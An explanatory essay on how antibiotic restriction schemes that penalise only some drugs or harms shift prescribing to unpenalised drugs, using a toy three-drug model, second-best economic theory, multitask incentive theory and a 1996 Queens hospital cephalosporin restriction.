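# Penalising only some harms of prescribing: how use shifts to drugs whose harms carry no penalty

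## The harms of an antibiotic prescription that fall on other people

A course of antibiotics can cure the patient who takes it and still harm other people. It favours resistant bacteria, which then spread, and it helps *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel bacterium that causes diarrhoea and sometimes fatal colitis, to reach new patients. For this reason, Van Schooneveld (2011), in *Antimicrobial stewardship*, repeats an older description of antibiotics as "societal" drugs. Stewardship usually means organised efforts by a hospital or health system to improve and limit antibiotic use, often by making certain drugs harder or less attractive to prescribe. Many such schemes cover only some drugs or some harms, so prescribing can shift to drugs that aren't covered or whose harms aren't.

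A 78-year-old woman arrives at hospital feverish and confused, with a cough and a cloudy urine sample. Her doctor suspects pneumonia or a urinary infection. The laboratory will need a day or more to identify the bacterium and she is too ill to wait, so the doctor chooses a drug that should work against the likely bacteria (empiric treatment). Ceftriaxone, levofloxacin, piperacillin-tazobactam or meropenem would probably work, though the last two are broader than she is likely to need. If the infection turns out to be only in her bladder, nitrofurantoin or trimethoprim might be enough.

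Decisions like this one are routine. In a 2011 survey of 183 American hospitals, reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in *Vital Signs*, 37.1% of 11,282 patients were on an antibiotic for an active infection. Lower respiratory infections that began outside hospital made up 22.2% of the reasons for treatment. Van Schooneveld cites an estimate that up to half of hospital antibiotic use is inappropriate, and one hospital that classed 30% of its antibiotic days as unnecessary. The options should therefore include giving no antibiotic, though not for this patient.

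The first few drugs look much alike to the patient. With each, she risks treatment failure, an allergic reaction and a *C. difficile* infection. Other people also bear risks from her prescription. The next patient in the bay may pick up her resistant bacteria or her *C. difficile* spores, and the drug may no longer work for some later patient. Infection specialists use the term "collateral damage" for these ecological side effects of an antibiotic, namely resistance in other bacteria and *C. difficile* infection.

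### The drugs and how hospitals count them

Seven drugs or groups of drugs matter for what follows.

- Cephalosporins are relatives of penicillin that doctors sort into generations, from cephalexin (first) to ceftriaxone, cefotaxime and ceftazidime (third), which act on more of the bacteria that live in the gut.
- Fluoroquinolones, such as ciprofloxacin, levofloxacin and moxifloxacin, block enzymes that bacteria need to copy their DNA, and between them they treat both lung and urinary infections.
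- Clindamycin stops bacteria from making proteins and serves mostly against skin, dental and some deep infections.
- Piperacillin-tazobactam joins a broad penicillin to a compound that disables some of the bacterial enzymes that would otherwise destroy it.
- Carbapenems, including imipenem and meropenem, are very broad relatives of penicillin that hospitals try to keep for bacteria resistant to other drugs.
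- Nitrofurantoin reaches useful concentrations only in urine, so it treats bladder infections and little else.
- Trimethoprim blocks the production of folate in bacteria; doctors give it alone for urinary infections, or with sulfamethoxazole for a wider range.

Hospitals usually measure antibiotic use in days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days. A patient who receives two antibiotics on one day adds two days of therapy and one patient-day. National figures more often use defined daily doses, a standard adult dose for each drug, per 1,000 inhabitants. A day of meropenem counts the same as a day of nitrofurantoin in either unit, so a hospital's total can stay flat while the harm from its prescribing changes a lot.

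### How use selects resistance

A few of the bacteria in the woman's bowel probably already carry a mutation or a gene that protects them from ceftriaxone. The drug kills the susceptible bacteria around them, and the resistant ones multiply to fill the space. She may never notice, since these are not the bacteria that made her ill. But she sheds them, and they spread to other people on hands and surfaces. Some of those people will later have an infection that ceftriaxone cannot treat.

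Van Schooneveld cites studies that link heavier antibiotic use to more resistance in comparisons between countries, communities, hospitals and individual patients. He also cites a survey in which the share of *Escherichia coli* (the most common cause of urinary infections) resistant to fluoroquinolones rose from 4.1% to 31.8% between 1999 and 2008. This rise alone cannot show that prescribing caused it, and the comparisons are better evidence.

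Resistance to one drug often extends to the rest of its class, and use of an older drug can also promote resistance to newer ones in the same family. *Allogenous Selection of Mutational Collateral Resistance* (Baquero, Martínez and colleagues, 2021) describes how this can happen with the β-lactams, the family that includes penicillins, cephalosporins and carbapenems. Ampicillin, an old penicillin, favours bacteria with genes for enzymes that break penicillins down. The more copies of those genes there are, the more likely one is to mutate and produce an extended-spectrum β-lactamase (ESBL), an enzyme that also destroys third-generation cephalosporins. In laboratory work on one family of enzymes, the cephalosporin ceftazidime was probably a stronger driver of resistance to carbapenems than the carbapenems themselves. A hospital that replaced the carbapenem meropenem with ceftazidime could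 therefore keep selecting for the resistance it hoped to prevent. Baquero and colleagues warn that some of the experiments had few replicates, and it is unclear how far the laboratory results apply to a real ward.

Genes for resistance to several unrelated classes of antibiotic often sit on a single plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. Using any one of those drugs then favours bacteria that carry the whole set of genes.

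### How an antibiotic opens the gut to *C. difficile*

*C. difficile* spreads as spores, a dormant and very tough form of the cell. Swallowed spores survive stomach acid, but in a healthy bowel most develop no further, partly because of bile salts. The liver releases bile salts such as taurocholate, which prompt spores to germinate, but ordinary gut bacteria convert these into others, such as lithocholate, which inhibit germination. *Clostridioides difficile detection and infection in children* explains that when those bacteria die, the conversion slows, taurocholate accumulates and the spores germinate.

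The growing cells then eat the food that the missing bacteria would have eaten, multiply, and release two main toxins. These enter the cells that line the colon and disable proteins that maintain the cells' internal skeleton and the seals between cells, according to *The emerging view on the roles of butyrate in Clostridioides difficile pathogenesis* (Dobrila and Hryckowian, 2025). The lining leaks and becomes inflamed, and diarrhoea follows. The bacteria also form new spores, which leave the body in the stool. Alcohol hand gel does not kill the spores. *Environmental approaches to controlling Clostridioides difficile infection in healthcare settings* reports that their number on a surface falls by only half a log10 in 14 months, so about a third are still viable.

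A patient can remain vulnerable to *C. difficile* after finishing an antibiotic. *Doxycycline and Tigecycline* (Hung, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reports that the disturbance of the gut bacteria may persist for more than eight weeks after the last dose. A patient can also put others at risk without falling ill. About one in ten people admitted to hospital carry *C. difficile* without symptoms, and an antibiotic can make a carrier shed more of it.

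All antibiotics disturb the gut, but to widely differing degrees. *Antibiotic and Nonantibiotic Drugs Associated With Clostridioides difficile Infection Risk* (2026) compared 16,196 people over 65 who had a first *C. difficile* infection with 549,831 controls, and estimated how much each oral drug raised the odds of infection. Clindamycin multiplied the odds by 16.8, amoxicillin-clavulanate (another penicillin with a protective partner) by 6.1, ciprofloxacin by 3.8 and cephalexin by 3.1. The study covered only outpatient prescriptions, so it leaves out the injected drugs that hospital wards rely on. *The global burden and trend of Clostridioides difficile* includes an analysis of adverse-event reports to the American drug regulator, which depend on what doctors think to report. Carbapenems ranked second, after clindamycin, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole ranked lowest, though its interval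 (0.5 to 23.4) is so wide that its rank is close to a guess.

Reviews usually rank clindamycin, fluoroquinolones and cephalosporins, above all the third generation, as carrying the highest risk of *C. difficile* infection. This ranking is uncertain. *Risk factors for Clostridium difficile infections* (2017) found large disagreements between studies of most classes, and the evidence on piperacillin-tazobactam is conflicting. *Effects of Antibiotic Stewardship Program on Antibiotic Consumption* (2026) bears directly on substitution, the use of another drug in place of a penalised one, because it held total days of therapy constant, so that an extra day of one class meant a day less of the others. An extra day of fluoroquinolone raised the incidence of *C. difficile*, while an extra day of cephalosporin lowered it. The study could not separate the effects of individual classes. Cephalosporins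 most likely did less harm than the mix of drugs they replaced, which does not show that they are safe.

### How much of the harm reaches other people

These risk figures cover only the person who takes the drug. There is less evidence on harms to other people, and it comes from studies of hospital wards and beds.

Brown, Valenta and colleagues (2015), in *Hospital Ward Antibiotic Prescribing and the Risks of Clostridium difficile Infection*, followed 34,298 inpatients on the 16 wards of one teaching hospital, 255 of whom developed the infection. Antibiotic use ranged from 217 to 564 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days across the wards. Each 10% increase in a ward's use was associated with a 34% higher risk of infection, after adjustment for differences between patients. The association was the same in patients who had recently taken antibiotics and those who had not, as one would expect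 if one patient's prescription can harm others on the ward. However, the study compared only 16 wards, and adjustment cannot fully account for the differences between them.

A narrower 2016 study by Freedberg and colleagues examined more than 100,000 pairs of patients who occupied the same bed one after the other in four New York hospitals. CIDRAP's *Prior bed occupants may raise risk for hospital C diff* reports that 0.72% of second occupants developed C. diff when the first had received antibiotics, compared with 0.43% when the first had received none. That is a 67% increase in relative risk, or 22% after adjustment for other differences. If the antibiotics caused all of that 22% (the study was observational, so they may not have), there is roughly one extra infection for every thousand patients who take over a bed from someone given antibiotics. The risk from a single prescription is tiny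 and easy for a doctor to disregard, but a large hospital fills its beds tens of thousands of times a year.

The best counter-evidence, which suggests that the harm falls mainly on the patient who takes the drug, comes from an American intensive care unit. In *Longitudinal genomic surveillance of carriage and transmission of Clostridioides difficile*, Miles-Jay, Snitkin and colleagues (2023) took daily samples from patients for nine months and sequenced every strain they found. Only about 1% of patients who tested negative on arrival caught *C. difficile* from someone else on the unit. Of 32 apparent acquisitions, the team could confidently match only six to another patient's strain, and they suspect that many of the others were in patients who had carried the bacterium undetected since arrival. Carriers had 24 times the risk of infection that non-carriers had, though this figure rests on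 only ten infections.

One unit with single rooms and good infection control may not be typical. *Whole-Genome Sequencing Reveals Nosocomial Clostridioides difficile Transmission* reports that in a Madrid hospital, the share of cases that sequencing could link to another case ranged from 3% to 60% depending on the strain. It seems safest to say that some of the harm of *C. difficile* falls on other people, that the fraction varies with the strain and the hospital, and that nobody has a good general figure for it. The harm of resistance falls more clearly on others, because most of the people it affects are future patients.

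### What counts as a price

An external harm is a harm of a treatment decision that falls on someone other than the person or organisation making the decision. A doctor who takes the patient's interests seriously already considers that patient's risk of colitis, so it is convenient to treat doctor and patient as one decider and count only harms to other people as external. But if a nursing home chooses a drug with its own rating in mind, harms to its residents are also external.

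An external harm is penalised when it counts against an option in the decision-maker's rules, payments or objective. The penalty need not be financial. A restriction allows a drug only for listed indications or with approval, so prescribing it means a phone call, a delay and perhaps an argument for the doctor. Van Schooneveld notes that approval schemes create tension with prescribers and that some doctors find ways round them, as people tend to do with penalties. Under a payment target, a hospital or practice loses part of its income if it uses too much of a named drug. A poor public rating damages reputation and sometimes drives away customers.

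Software that recommends treatment can also penalise only some harms, using an explicit formula. Suppose the designer scores each drug as *B* − *λH*, where *B* is the expected benefit to the patient, *H* is the harm the designer has chosen to count and *λ* is the weight on that harm. The program recommends the drug with the highest score. Any harm missing from *H* has no effect on the score, however large that harm is.

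All four devices alter a comparison between options, and for the woman of 78 the options were close to begin with. Ten minutes on the telephone would be enough to turn her doctor from levofloxacin to ceftriaxone. (Doctors do also care about harms that carry no price. "Unpriced" describes the scheme and implies nothing about anyone's conscience.)

Schemes cannot charge whoever caused an infection, though that would be ideal, because its source cannot be reliably traced. *Clostridioides difficile infections and beyond* (Ahmed, El-Lakany and colleagues, 2026) discusses a hospital in Guangzhou where sequencing found 335 pairs of patients with nearly identical strains. Only 2.7% of the pairs had shared a ward, and 71.0% had no traceable connection. Even a close match does not show who infected whom, or whether both patients caught the strain from a third source. If investigators cannot trace an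 infection to another patient, they cannot trace it to a prescription. So schemes charge for something that can be counted, usually the use of a named drug or an institution's total of one kind of infection.

The result is partial coverage, in which penalties apply to some external harms, or some drugs, but not others. A restriction on fluoroquinolones, for example, discourages all the harms those drugs cause but leaves out other drugs. If the doctor prescribes ceftriaxone instead, the ESBL-producing bacteria and *C. difficile* that it favours carry no penalty. A 1998 editorial named this shift "squeezing the balloon".

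A penalty on *C. difficile* infections applies to every drug, at least in principle, but does not cover resistance. A hospital under such a penalty might switch from ciprofloxacin to trimethoprim for bladder infections, leading to fewer cases of colitis but more *E. coli* that trimethoprim cannot treat. Restricting more drugs will not necessarily solve this problem, because the scheme still does not measure resistance. Prescribing can shift whether a scheme leaves out a drug or a kind of harm. Whether the shift does net harm depends on how many prescriptions change and how much worse or better the replacement drug is.

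## A small model of when a penalty reduces harm and when it moves it

Suppose a hospital has three drugs for the same infection. The numbers below are invented. The benefit column allows for the patient's own risks, such as colitis, and the two harm columns cover only harm to other people. Net value is the benefit minus both harms.

| Drug | Benefit | Resistance harm | *C. difficile* harm | External harm | Net value |
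|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 8.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6.5 |

Doctors prescribe the drug with the highest score, which is the benefit minus any harms that the hospital prices, each counted in full.

| Drug | Score with no penalty | Score with resistance priced | Score with both harms priced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

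With no penalty, doctors prescribe drug A, which causes an external harm of 4. If the hospital penalises only resistance, they switch to drug B, external harm rises to 6, and net value falls from 6 to 3. If it penalises both harms, they switch to drug C, external harm falls to 2, and net value rises to 6.5.

Resistance harm falls from 3 to 1 in both reforms, so readers of a report that tracks only resistance could not tell the bad reform from the good one. Adding cure rates to the report would make the bad reform look better than the good one, because patients lose 1 point of benefit in the move to drug B and 1.5 in the move to drug C.

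Changing the size of the resistance penalty doesn't help. If resistance counts at less than half its full value, doctors stay with A, and above half they go to B. No weight leads them to drug C, because B and drug C cause equal resistance and B is slightly better for the patient. A small price on *C. difficile* harm does help. With resistance priced in full, *C. difficile* harm has to count at only a little over an eighth of its true value before drug C overtakes B. A hospital that can put only a rough figure on a harm may therefore do much better by including the rough figure than by leaving the harm out. (If it prices *C. difficile* alone, doctors stay with A and nothing changes, so partial coverage can also be merely useless.)

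### Where the courses go

In this example, every course that leaves drug A goes to drug B. On a real ward, some patients would get B, some would get drug C and some would get no drug. A replacement's diversion share is the fraction of courses leaving the penalised drug that go to that replacement. "No drug" counts as a replacement, so it has a diversion share too.

Write *a* for the external harm of one course of A, and *r* for the average harm of what replaces it, with each replacement weighted by its diversion share:

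*r* = *s*₁*h*₁ + *s*₂*h*₂ + …

*s* is a diversion share, and *h* is the external harm per course of that replacement. A penalty on A lowers external harm only if *a* is greater than *r*.

Suppose prescribers replace 100 courses of A, 70 with B, 20 with drug C and 10 with no drug. The courses of A would have caused 400 units of harm. The replacements cause 420 + 40 + 0 = 460, so harm rises by 60. If the split is 40, 40 and 20 instead, the replacements cause 240 + 80 + 0 = 320, and harm falls by 80. With these three drugs, harm rises whenever B's share is more than drug C's share plus twice the untreated share.

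That sum treats "no drug" as harmless. This is right for a patient with a viral cough, and much hospital use may be of that kind, but it is badly wrong for a patient with pneumonia. An untreated infection can also harm other people, because it spreads or because it worsens until the patient needs a longer course of a broader drug. In the 40, 40, 20 case, the gain of 80 disappears if each untreated patient causes 4 units of harm to others.

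The rest of the damage falls on the patient and counts as lost benefit. Even if none of the 20 untreated patients needed an antibiotic, the other 80 lose 100 units of benefit in total by moving to drugs B and C. That exceeds the 80 units of harm avoided, so net value falls by 20. If all 20 did need treatment, another 200 units of benefit are lost. A fall in external harm is therefore not enough to justify a penalty, though it is usually necessary if doctors were already choosing the drug that suited their patients best.

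Diversion shares are hard to predict. A hospital's most-used drugs are a poor guide, because the first courses to be switched from A are those for which another drug was nearly as good, and the hospital may seldom use that drug. Harm per course can also vary. A hospital's thousandth course of B may do more damage than its tenth. Where genes for resistance to A and B are on the same plasmid, B may continue to select for resistance to A, so the figure for B's harm has to include that resistance.

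### Noisy and exact choice

Prescribers don't always pick the drug with the highest score, because they have habits, make misjudgements, and know things about patients that no score includes. A common way to model this is the logit rule, which makes the probability of choosing a drug proportional to *e*^(score/scale). Choice is close to random when the scale is large, and as the scale shrinks towards zero, the prescriber becomes certain to pick the drug with the highest score.

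At a scale of 1 and with no penalty, 63% of courses are drug A, 23% are drug B and 14% are drug C, and mean external harm is about 4.18. Penalising only resistance raises mean external harm to about 4.40. For an exact maximiser, the same penalty raises harm from 4 to 6.

| Scale of the noise | Mean harm, no penalty | Mean harm, resistance priced | Mean harm, both priced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 3.15 |
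| 1 | 4.18 | 4.40 | 2.81 |
| 0.5 | 4.14 | 4.84 | 2.54 |
| 0.25 | 4.03 | 5.50 | 2.24 |
| 0 (exact) | 4.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 |

The diversion shares explain the middle column. At a scale of 1, the resistance penalty moves about 44 courses in every 100 away from A. About 62% of these go to B and 38% to drug C, so *r* is 4.49 against an *a* of 4, and the damage is small. An exact maximiser sends all of them to B, because B beats drug C by half a point on the hospital's score, which leaves out the 4 extra units of *C. difficile* harm that come with B. Noisy prescribers often choose drug C by accident because the gap in scores is so small.

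More exact choice always raises the average score. With resistance alone priced, going from a scale of 1 to exact choice raises the average score from 7.66 to 8 and cuts average net value from 4.63 to 3. When the hospital prices both harms, the score and the net value are the same number, so whatever raises one raises the other, here from 6.25 to 6.5. (AI researchers have a theorem along these lines about incomplete objectives.)

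Complete coverage guarantees this improvement only for net value, not for harm. If a fourth drug has a benefit of 14 and an external harm of 7, an exact maximiser who faces both penalties will choose it. Harm then rises from 2 to 7, even though the choice is correct on the model's values.

A second caveat is that some of the noise may come from allergies and kidney function, which the score omits, rather than from carelessness. Removing careless variation does good under complete coverage, but the logit formula is the same for both kinds. A doctor at the bedside is probably somewhere in the middle of the table, while a hospital that gives every doctor the same order form, with B at the top, is nearer the bottom row.

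### Lipsey and Lancaster on the second best

Economists first worked out this problem for taxes, tariffs and monopolies. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1973, a corrected reprint of their 1956 paper), Lipsey and Lancaster observed that writers in apparently separate fields had kept rediscovering the same theorem. The best possible state of an economy requires several conditions to hold, for instance that every price equals marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit). If one of these conditions cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy.

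*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) quotes Lancaster's own description of the theory's proof. The proof first finds the ordinary optimum and its conditions, then maximises again with an extra constraint that prevents one of those conditions from being met. This constraint adds a term to the equation for every good whose quantity affects the blocked condition, so the old rule for that good no longer holds. Lancaster's illustration was an economy with a competitive sector, a monopoly that nobody can change and a regulated monopoly. The best price for the regulated monopoly is generally above marginal cost, but it would equal marginal cost if the other monopoly didn't exist.

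Half a century later, Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, went back over an example of his own that is closer to prescribing. A small country makes good X and imports Y and Z. Imports of Z carry a fixed duty that the government can't remove, and X is untaxed, so people buy too much X and too little Z. The best duty on Y depends on what people buy with it or in place of it:

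- If Y is a substitute for both X and Z, the best duty is above zero but below the duty on Z.
- If people use Y together with X, the best duty is higher than the duty on Z, because dearer Y also discourages X.
- If people use Y together with Z, the best policy is to subsidise Y.

The same reasoning gives the best penalty for drug A when its replacements carry none. Imagine raising the penalty *t* very slightly, so that one more course leaves A. The doctor who moves it was close to indifferent at the old penalty, so the patient loses about *t* in benefit. Other people are spared *a* and suffer *r*. The move is worth making as long as *t* is less than *a* − *r*, so the best penalty is

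*t* = *a* − *r*

In the 40, 40, 20 case this comes to 4 − 3.2 = 0.8, a fifth of the harm that A actually does. In the 70, 20, 10 case it is −0.6, which means that the hospital should make A slightly easier to prescribe. The full penalty of 4 is right if the replacements are harmless, or if each already carries a penalty equal to its own harm. Lipsey makes the corresponding point about economic policy, where removing a distortion is sure to help only in an "imaginary one-distortion world". (The formula treats the penalty as a payment that somebody else receives. If it is ten minutes on the telephone, those minutes are a cost too.)

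*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) separates the theorem's mathematics from its economic reading and argues that it applies in many other domains. Prescribing does not quite fit two of the assumptions in the philosopher Schwarz's summary: that the features of a situation are continuous variables, and that one measure ranks every combination of them. For a single patient there is no halfway point between drug A and drug C, so in the example a rising resistance penalty had no effect until it reached half of its full value, when every course moved at once. Across thousands of patients the shares do move smoothly, and the formula for *t* is a reasonable approximation. The single measure of value is a bigger problem, because the table simply assumes how bad a case of colitis this month is relative to an untreatable infection in ten years.

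 No hospital has such a rate.

The theorem also assumes that everything in the economy depends on everything else. Early critics objected that it doesn't apply where two parts of an economy don't affect each other. Lipsey accepts the logic but knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases. Prescribing has some obvious ones. Clindamycin for a dental abscess doesn't compete with nitrofurantoin for a bladder infection, and the list of plausible replacements for any one use is short. Lipsey thought the second-best optimum for a whole economy was far too complex to calculate, but predicting what doctors will prescribe in place of levofloxacin for pneumonia is a much smaller problem.

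In the theorem, nobody can unblock the blocked condition, but a hospital that leaves *C. difficile* out of a scheme may have chosen to, since it counts those infections anyway. Resistance is a better match because it is difficult to trace a resistant infection to a prescription. *Second‐Best Theory* (2017) describes how modern work attributes distortions partly to limits on governments' policy instruments, and this difficulty is one such limit.

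Economists still disagree about what to do when nobody can calculate the second-best policy. Ng argued that, under quite general conditions, it is then best to apply the ordinary first-best rules one at a time, which here would mean setting the penalty on A equal to all of its own harm. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, replied that the effect of any one change depends on its context. Ng answered in *Theory of third best* that useful piecemeal policies may exist if governments use them appropriately. For antibiotics, Lipsey's argument is stronger, mainly because the context is fairly easy to discover. A hospital can ask its doctors what they would prescribe instead, and check the pharmacy records a month later.

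### Holmström and Milgrom on measured and unmeasured tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. In their model, a worker (the agent) divides effort among several tasks for an employer (the principal). Each extra unit of effort is harder on the worker than the last. The employer has only imperfect measures of the work, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to those measures.

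Their main illustration is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking, and a teacher who spends more effort on the first has less for the second. Suppose the test measures basic skills without error. Let *v*₁ be the value of a little more basic teaching, *v*₂ the value of a little more teaching of higher skills, and *d* the amount of the second that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of the first. The best bonus per unit of basic skills is then

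*v*₁ − *d* × *v*₂

In the paper, *d* is a ratio of two second derivatives of the teacher's cost function, but it plays the same role as a diversion share. The formula has the same form as *t* = *a* − *r*, except that the good produced by the bonus replaces the harm prevented by the penalty. The bonus can also be negative, even though basic skills are valuable. Errors in the test reduce a positive bonus further because a risk-averse teacher dislikes pay that depends on luck, but the argument doesn't depend on risk aversion.

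A starker result concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The builder doesn't care how he divides his hours between tasks, and he will work a certain number of hours without a bonus. If the owner offers him even a tiny bonus for punctuality, he spends every hour on punctuality. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum and no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. He behaves like the exact maximiser in the table above, who sends every course to B for half a point.

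Substitution arises for different reasons in teaching and prescribing. A teacher has limited effort, so spending time on one task makes it harder to do another. In prescribing, the doctor's effort matters little, and drugs replace one another because the patient needs only one of them. This probably makes substitution stronger in prescribing, at least for patients too ill to go without treatment.

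The case for having no incentive at all is weaker on a ward than in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a builder. A builder on a fixed sum is willing to divide his time however the owner asks, but a doctor under no penalty prefers A because it is best for her patient. Removing a bad penalty therefore only returns the hospital to its original net value of 6, when 6.5 is possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The hospital can't divide the harms between doctors in this way, because a single course of ceftriaxone can cause both kinds.

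One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies does apply to prescribing. An employer can encourage a task it cannot measure by making competing tasks less attractive, and they treat constraints as substitutes for incentives where performance is hard to assess. They place their results within the theory of the second best, where the usual advice is to tax or subsidise everything that matters rather than one input alone. In the three-drug example, a hospital that penalises resistance but cannot quantify *C. difficile* harm could add a flat penalty to drug B. Any penalty above half a point would move doctors to drug C, as would an equally small advantage for C, such as first place on the order form. An index that weights each drug by its harm extends the same idea to the whole pharmacy. However, the hospital needs to know beforehand that B is the likely replacement and the worse one.

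## Cephalosporin restriction in a New York hospital, 1995 to 1996

A hospital can restrict the likely replacement for a drug and still see the replacement's use rise. In 1996, a 500-bed community hospital in Queens, New York, restricted the whole cephalosporin class. It already required approval for imipenem, but imipenem use more than doubled. The term "squeezing the balloon" for such shifts comes from this episode.

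In 1990 the hospital had an outbreak of *Klebsiella*, a gut bacterium that causes pneumonia and bloodstream infections in hospital patients. The outbreak bacteria produced an ESBL, so third-generation cephalosporins were unreliable against them. Doctors needed approval to prescribe those cephalosporins, but the resistant *Klebsiella* still became more common over the next five years. In 1995 the laboratory identified 150 resistant isolates (bacteria grown from patients' samples), which made up 19.6% of all its *Klebsiella* isolates (Muder 1998, *Controlling Antibiotic Resistance*). About 40% of the resistant isolates were also resistant to cephamycins, which are closely related to cephalosporins but still work against many ESBL producers.

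Rahal, Urban and colleagues (1998), in *Class Restriction of Cephalosporin Use to Control Total Cephalosporin Resistance in Nosocomial Klebsiella*, tested whether restricting all cephalosporins would work better. From 1996, adult inpatients needed approval for any cephalosporin, except as a single dose before surgery or to treat bacterial meningitis or spontaneous bacterial peritonitis (an infection of fluid in the abdomen). Children and outpatients with gonorrhoea were also exempt.

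Cephalosporin use fell by 80.1% between 1995 and 1996. The incidence of ceftazidime-resistant *Klebsiella*, counting both infected patients and healthy carriers, fell by 44.0% across the hospital, by 70.9% in intensive care and by 87.5% in the surgical intensive care unit. Meanwhile, imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* rose by 68.7%. *Pseudomonas* thrives in damp places such as sinks and mostly infects people who are already very ill.

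### Where the cephalosporin courses went

Muder reports that cephalosporin use fell from 5,558 g to 1,106 g a month, while imipenem use rose from 197 g to 474 g. Assuming usual adult doses of 2 g a day for imipenem and 2 to 4 g for a cephalosporin, the hospital cut cephalosporin treatment by about 1,100 to 2,200 days a month and added about 140 days of imipenem. Imipenem's diversion share was therefore only about 6% to 12%, if all the extra imipenem went to patients who would otherwise have received a cephalosporin.

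The fate of the other nine-tenths is much less clear. Muder wanted to know how total antibiotic use and the use of alternatives such as ciprofloxacin had changed. Some of the missing days probably had no replacement. For example, the new rule allowed one dose of a cephalosporin before an operation, so any surgeon who used to continue the drug for two or three days afterwards would have had to stop or ask for approval.

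Imipenem needed approval in both years. In 1995 doctors could prescribe an older cephalosporin or a cephamycin without approval, but in 1996 those drugs needed it too, so the approval rule no longer put imipenem at a disadvantage to them. Approval also depends on what the approver thinks of the alternatives, and because a fifth of the hospital's *Klebsiella* produced an ESBL, an infection specialist would often have had good reason to approve imipenem.

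### Two verdicts on the same numbers

Rahal and colleagues acknowledged the resulting increase in imipenem resistance but concluded that the hospital had reduced bacteria resistant to multiple antibiotics overall within a year. All but one of the imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas* isolates were still susceptible to at least one other antibiotic.

John Burke was less impressed in his editorial in the same issue of *JAMA*, *Antibiotic resistance—squeezing the balloon?* Muder quotes his comparison with "squeezing a balloon—constraining one end causes the other end to bulge." Peterson (2005), in *Squeezing the antibiotic balloon*, summarises Burke as arguing that the gain against *Klebsiella* may have been offset by more resistance in *Pseudomonas*, making the result less helpful than the hospital wanted.

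The percentages can't decide between them, because a 69% rise from a small number may be fewer cases than a 44% fall from a large one. *Klebsiella* isolates fell from 150 to 84, a reduction of 66. Let *P* be the number of imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas* isolates in 1995, and *w* the harm of one extra *Pseudomonas* isolate relative to one *Klebsiella* isolate. On these two bacteria alone, total harm fell if

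*w* × 0.687 × *P* < 66

The weight at which the two changes cancel depends heavily on *P*:

| *Pseudomonas* isolates in 1995 (*P*) | Extra isolates in 1996 | Weight at which harm is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 34 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 69 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 137 | 0.48 |

Rahal and colleagues' verdict holds if the weight *w* is below the figure in the last column; if *w* is higher, the restriction did net harm. If *Pseudomonas* that other drugs can still treat doesn't count as multiply resistant, *w* is close to zero and the restriction succeeded whatever the value of *P*. A decent argument for a low weight is that *Klebsiella* can usually pass its ESBL genes to other bacteria on plasmids, while imipenem resistance in *Pseudomonas* more often comes from changes to the cell's own pumps and pores, which don't spread that way.

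The argument for a high weight is that doctors kept imipenem for bacteria like the Queens *Klebsiella*, so anything that makes it less effective weakens the fallback for the original problem. In 1996 the resistance was in *Pseudomonas*, and imipenem still worked against *Klebsiella*. *Rapid spread of carbapenem-resistant Klebsiella pneumoniae in New York City*, by Bratu, Landman and colleagues, later described *Klebsiella* that also resisted carbapenems, the class that includes imipenem. Nothing connects that spread to the restriction in Queens, but it suggests that having a working carbapenem was very important.

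The diversion share gives another way to reach the same balance. If that share was 6% to 12% and every replacement except imipenem was harmless to other people, a day of imipenem would have to do between 8 and 16 times the external harm of a day of cephalosporin before the restriction raised total harm. Ratios of that order are possible. If *P* was 50 and the two drugs caused all of the changes, each day of imipenem produced four to eight times as many resistant isolates as each day of cephalosporin. So a replacement that takes only a small share of the courses can cancel much of the benefit.

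But the other replacements surely did some harm too, and cephalosporins do more damage than their effect on *Klebsiella*. Muder suspected that methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) and resistant enterococci might have declined along with cephalosporin use, which would favour the restriction. Resistance to ciprofloxacin might have increased, which would count against it. He also noted that Rahal and colleagues did not report infection rates or deaths from infection, so it is unknown whether the replacements helped or harmed the patients who received them. The evidence from Queens makes the claim of an overall reduction plausible for the two bacteria that the hospital counted, but does not prove that total harm fell.

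### Did the restriction cause the changes?

The study compared one hospital with itself over two years, with no control hospital. Muder states that infection-control practices and surveillance methods were identical in both years, which would rule out the most obvious alternative explanation for the fall in *Klebsiella*, a change in hygiene or patient isolation. However, the outbreak had grown for five years and might have receded anyway, since hospitals tend to act when a problem is at its worst.

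Results from other hospitals make the effect on *Klebsiella* more credible. Peterson describes a hospital where Peña and colleagues replaced third-generation cephalosporins with imipenem and piperacillin-tazobactam, and the rate of ESBL-producing bacteria fell from 40% to zero. Van Schooneveld describes another outbreak, in which Tängdén and colleagues relied on advice and education instead of a ban. Cephalosporin use fell by 48%, carbapenem use did not change, and the outbreak abated. So a hospital can apparently reduce resistant *Klebsiella* without increasing imipenem use, at least if doctors have another replacement they will use.

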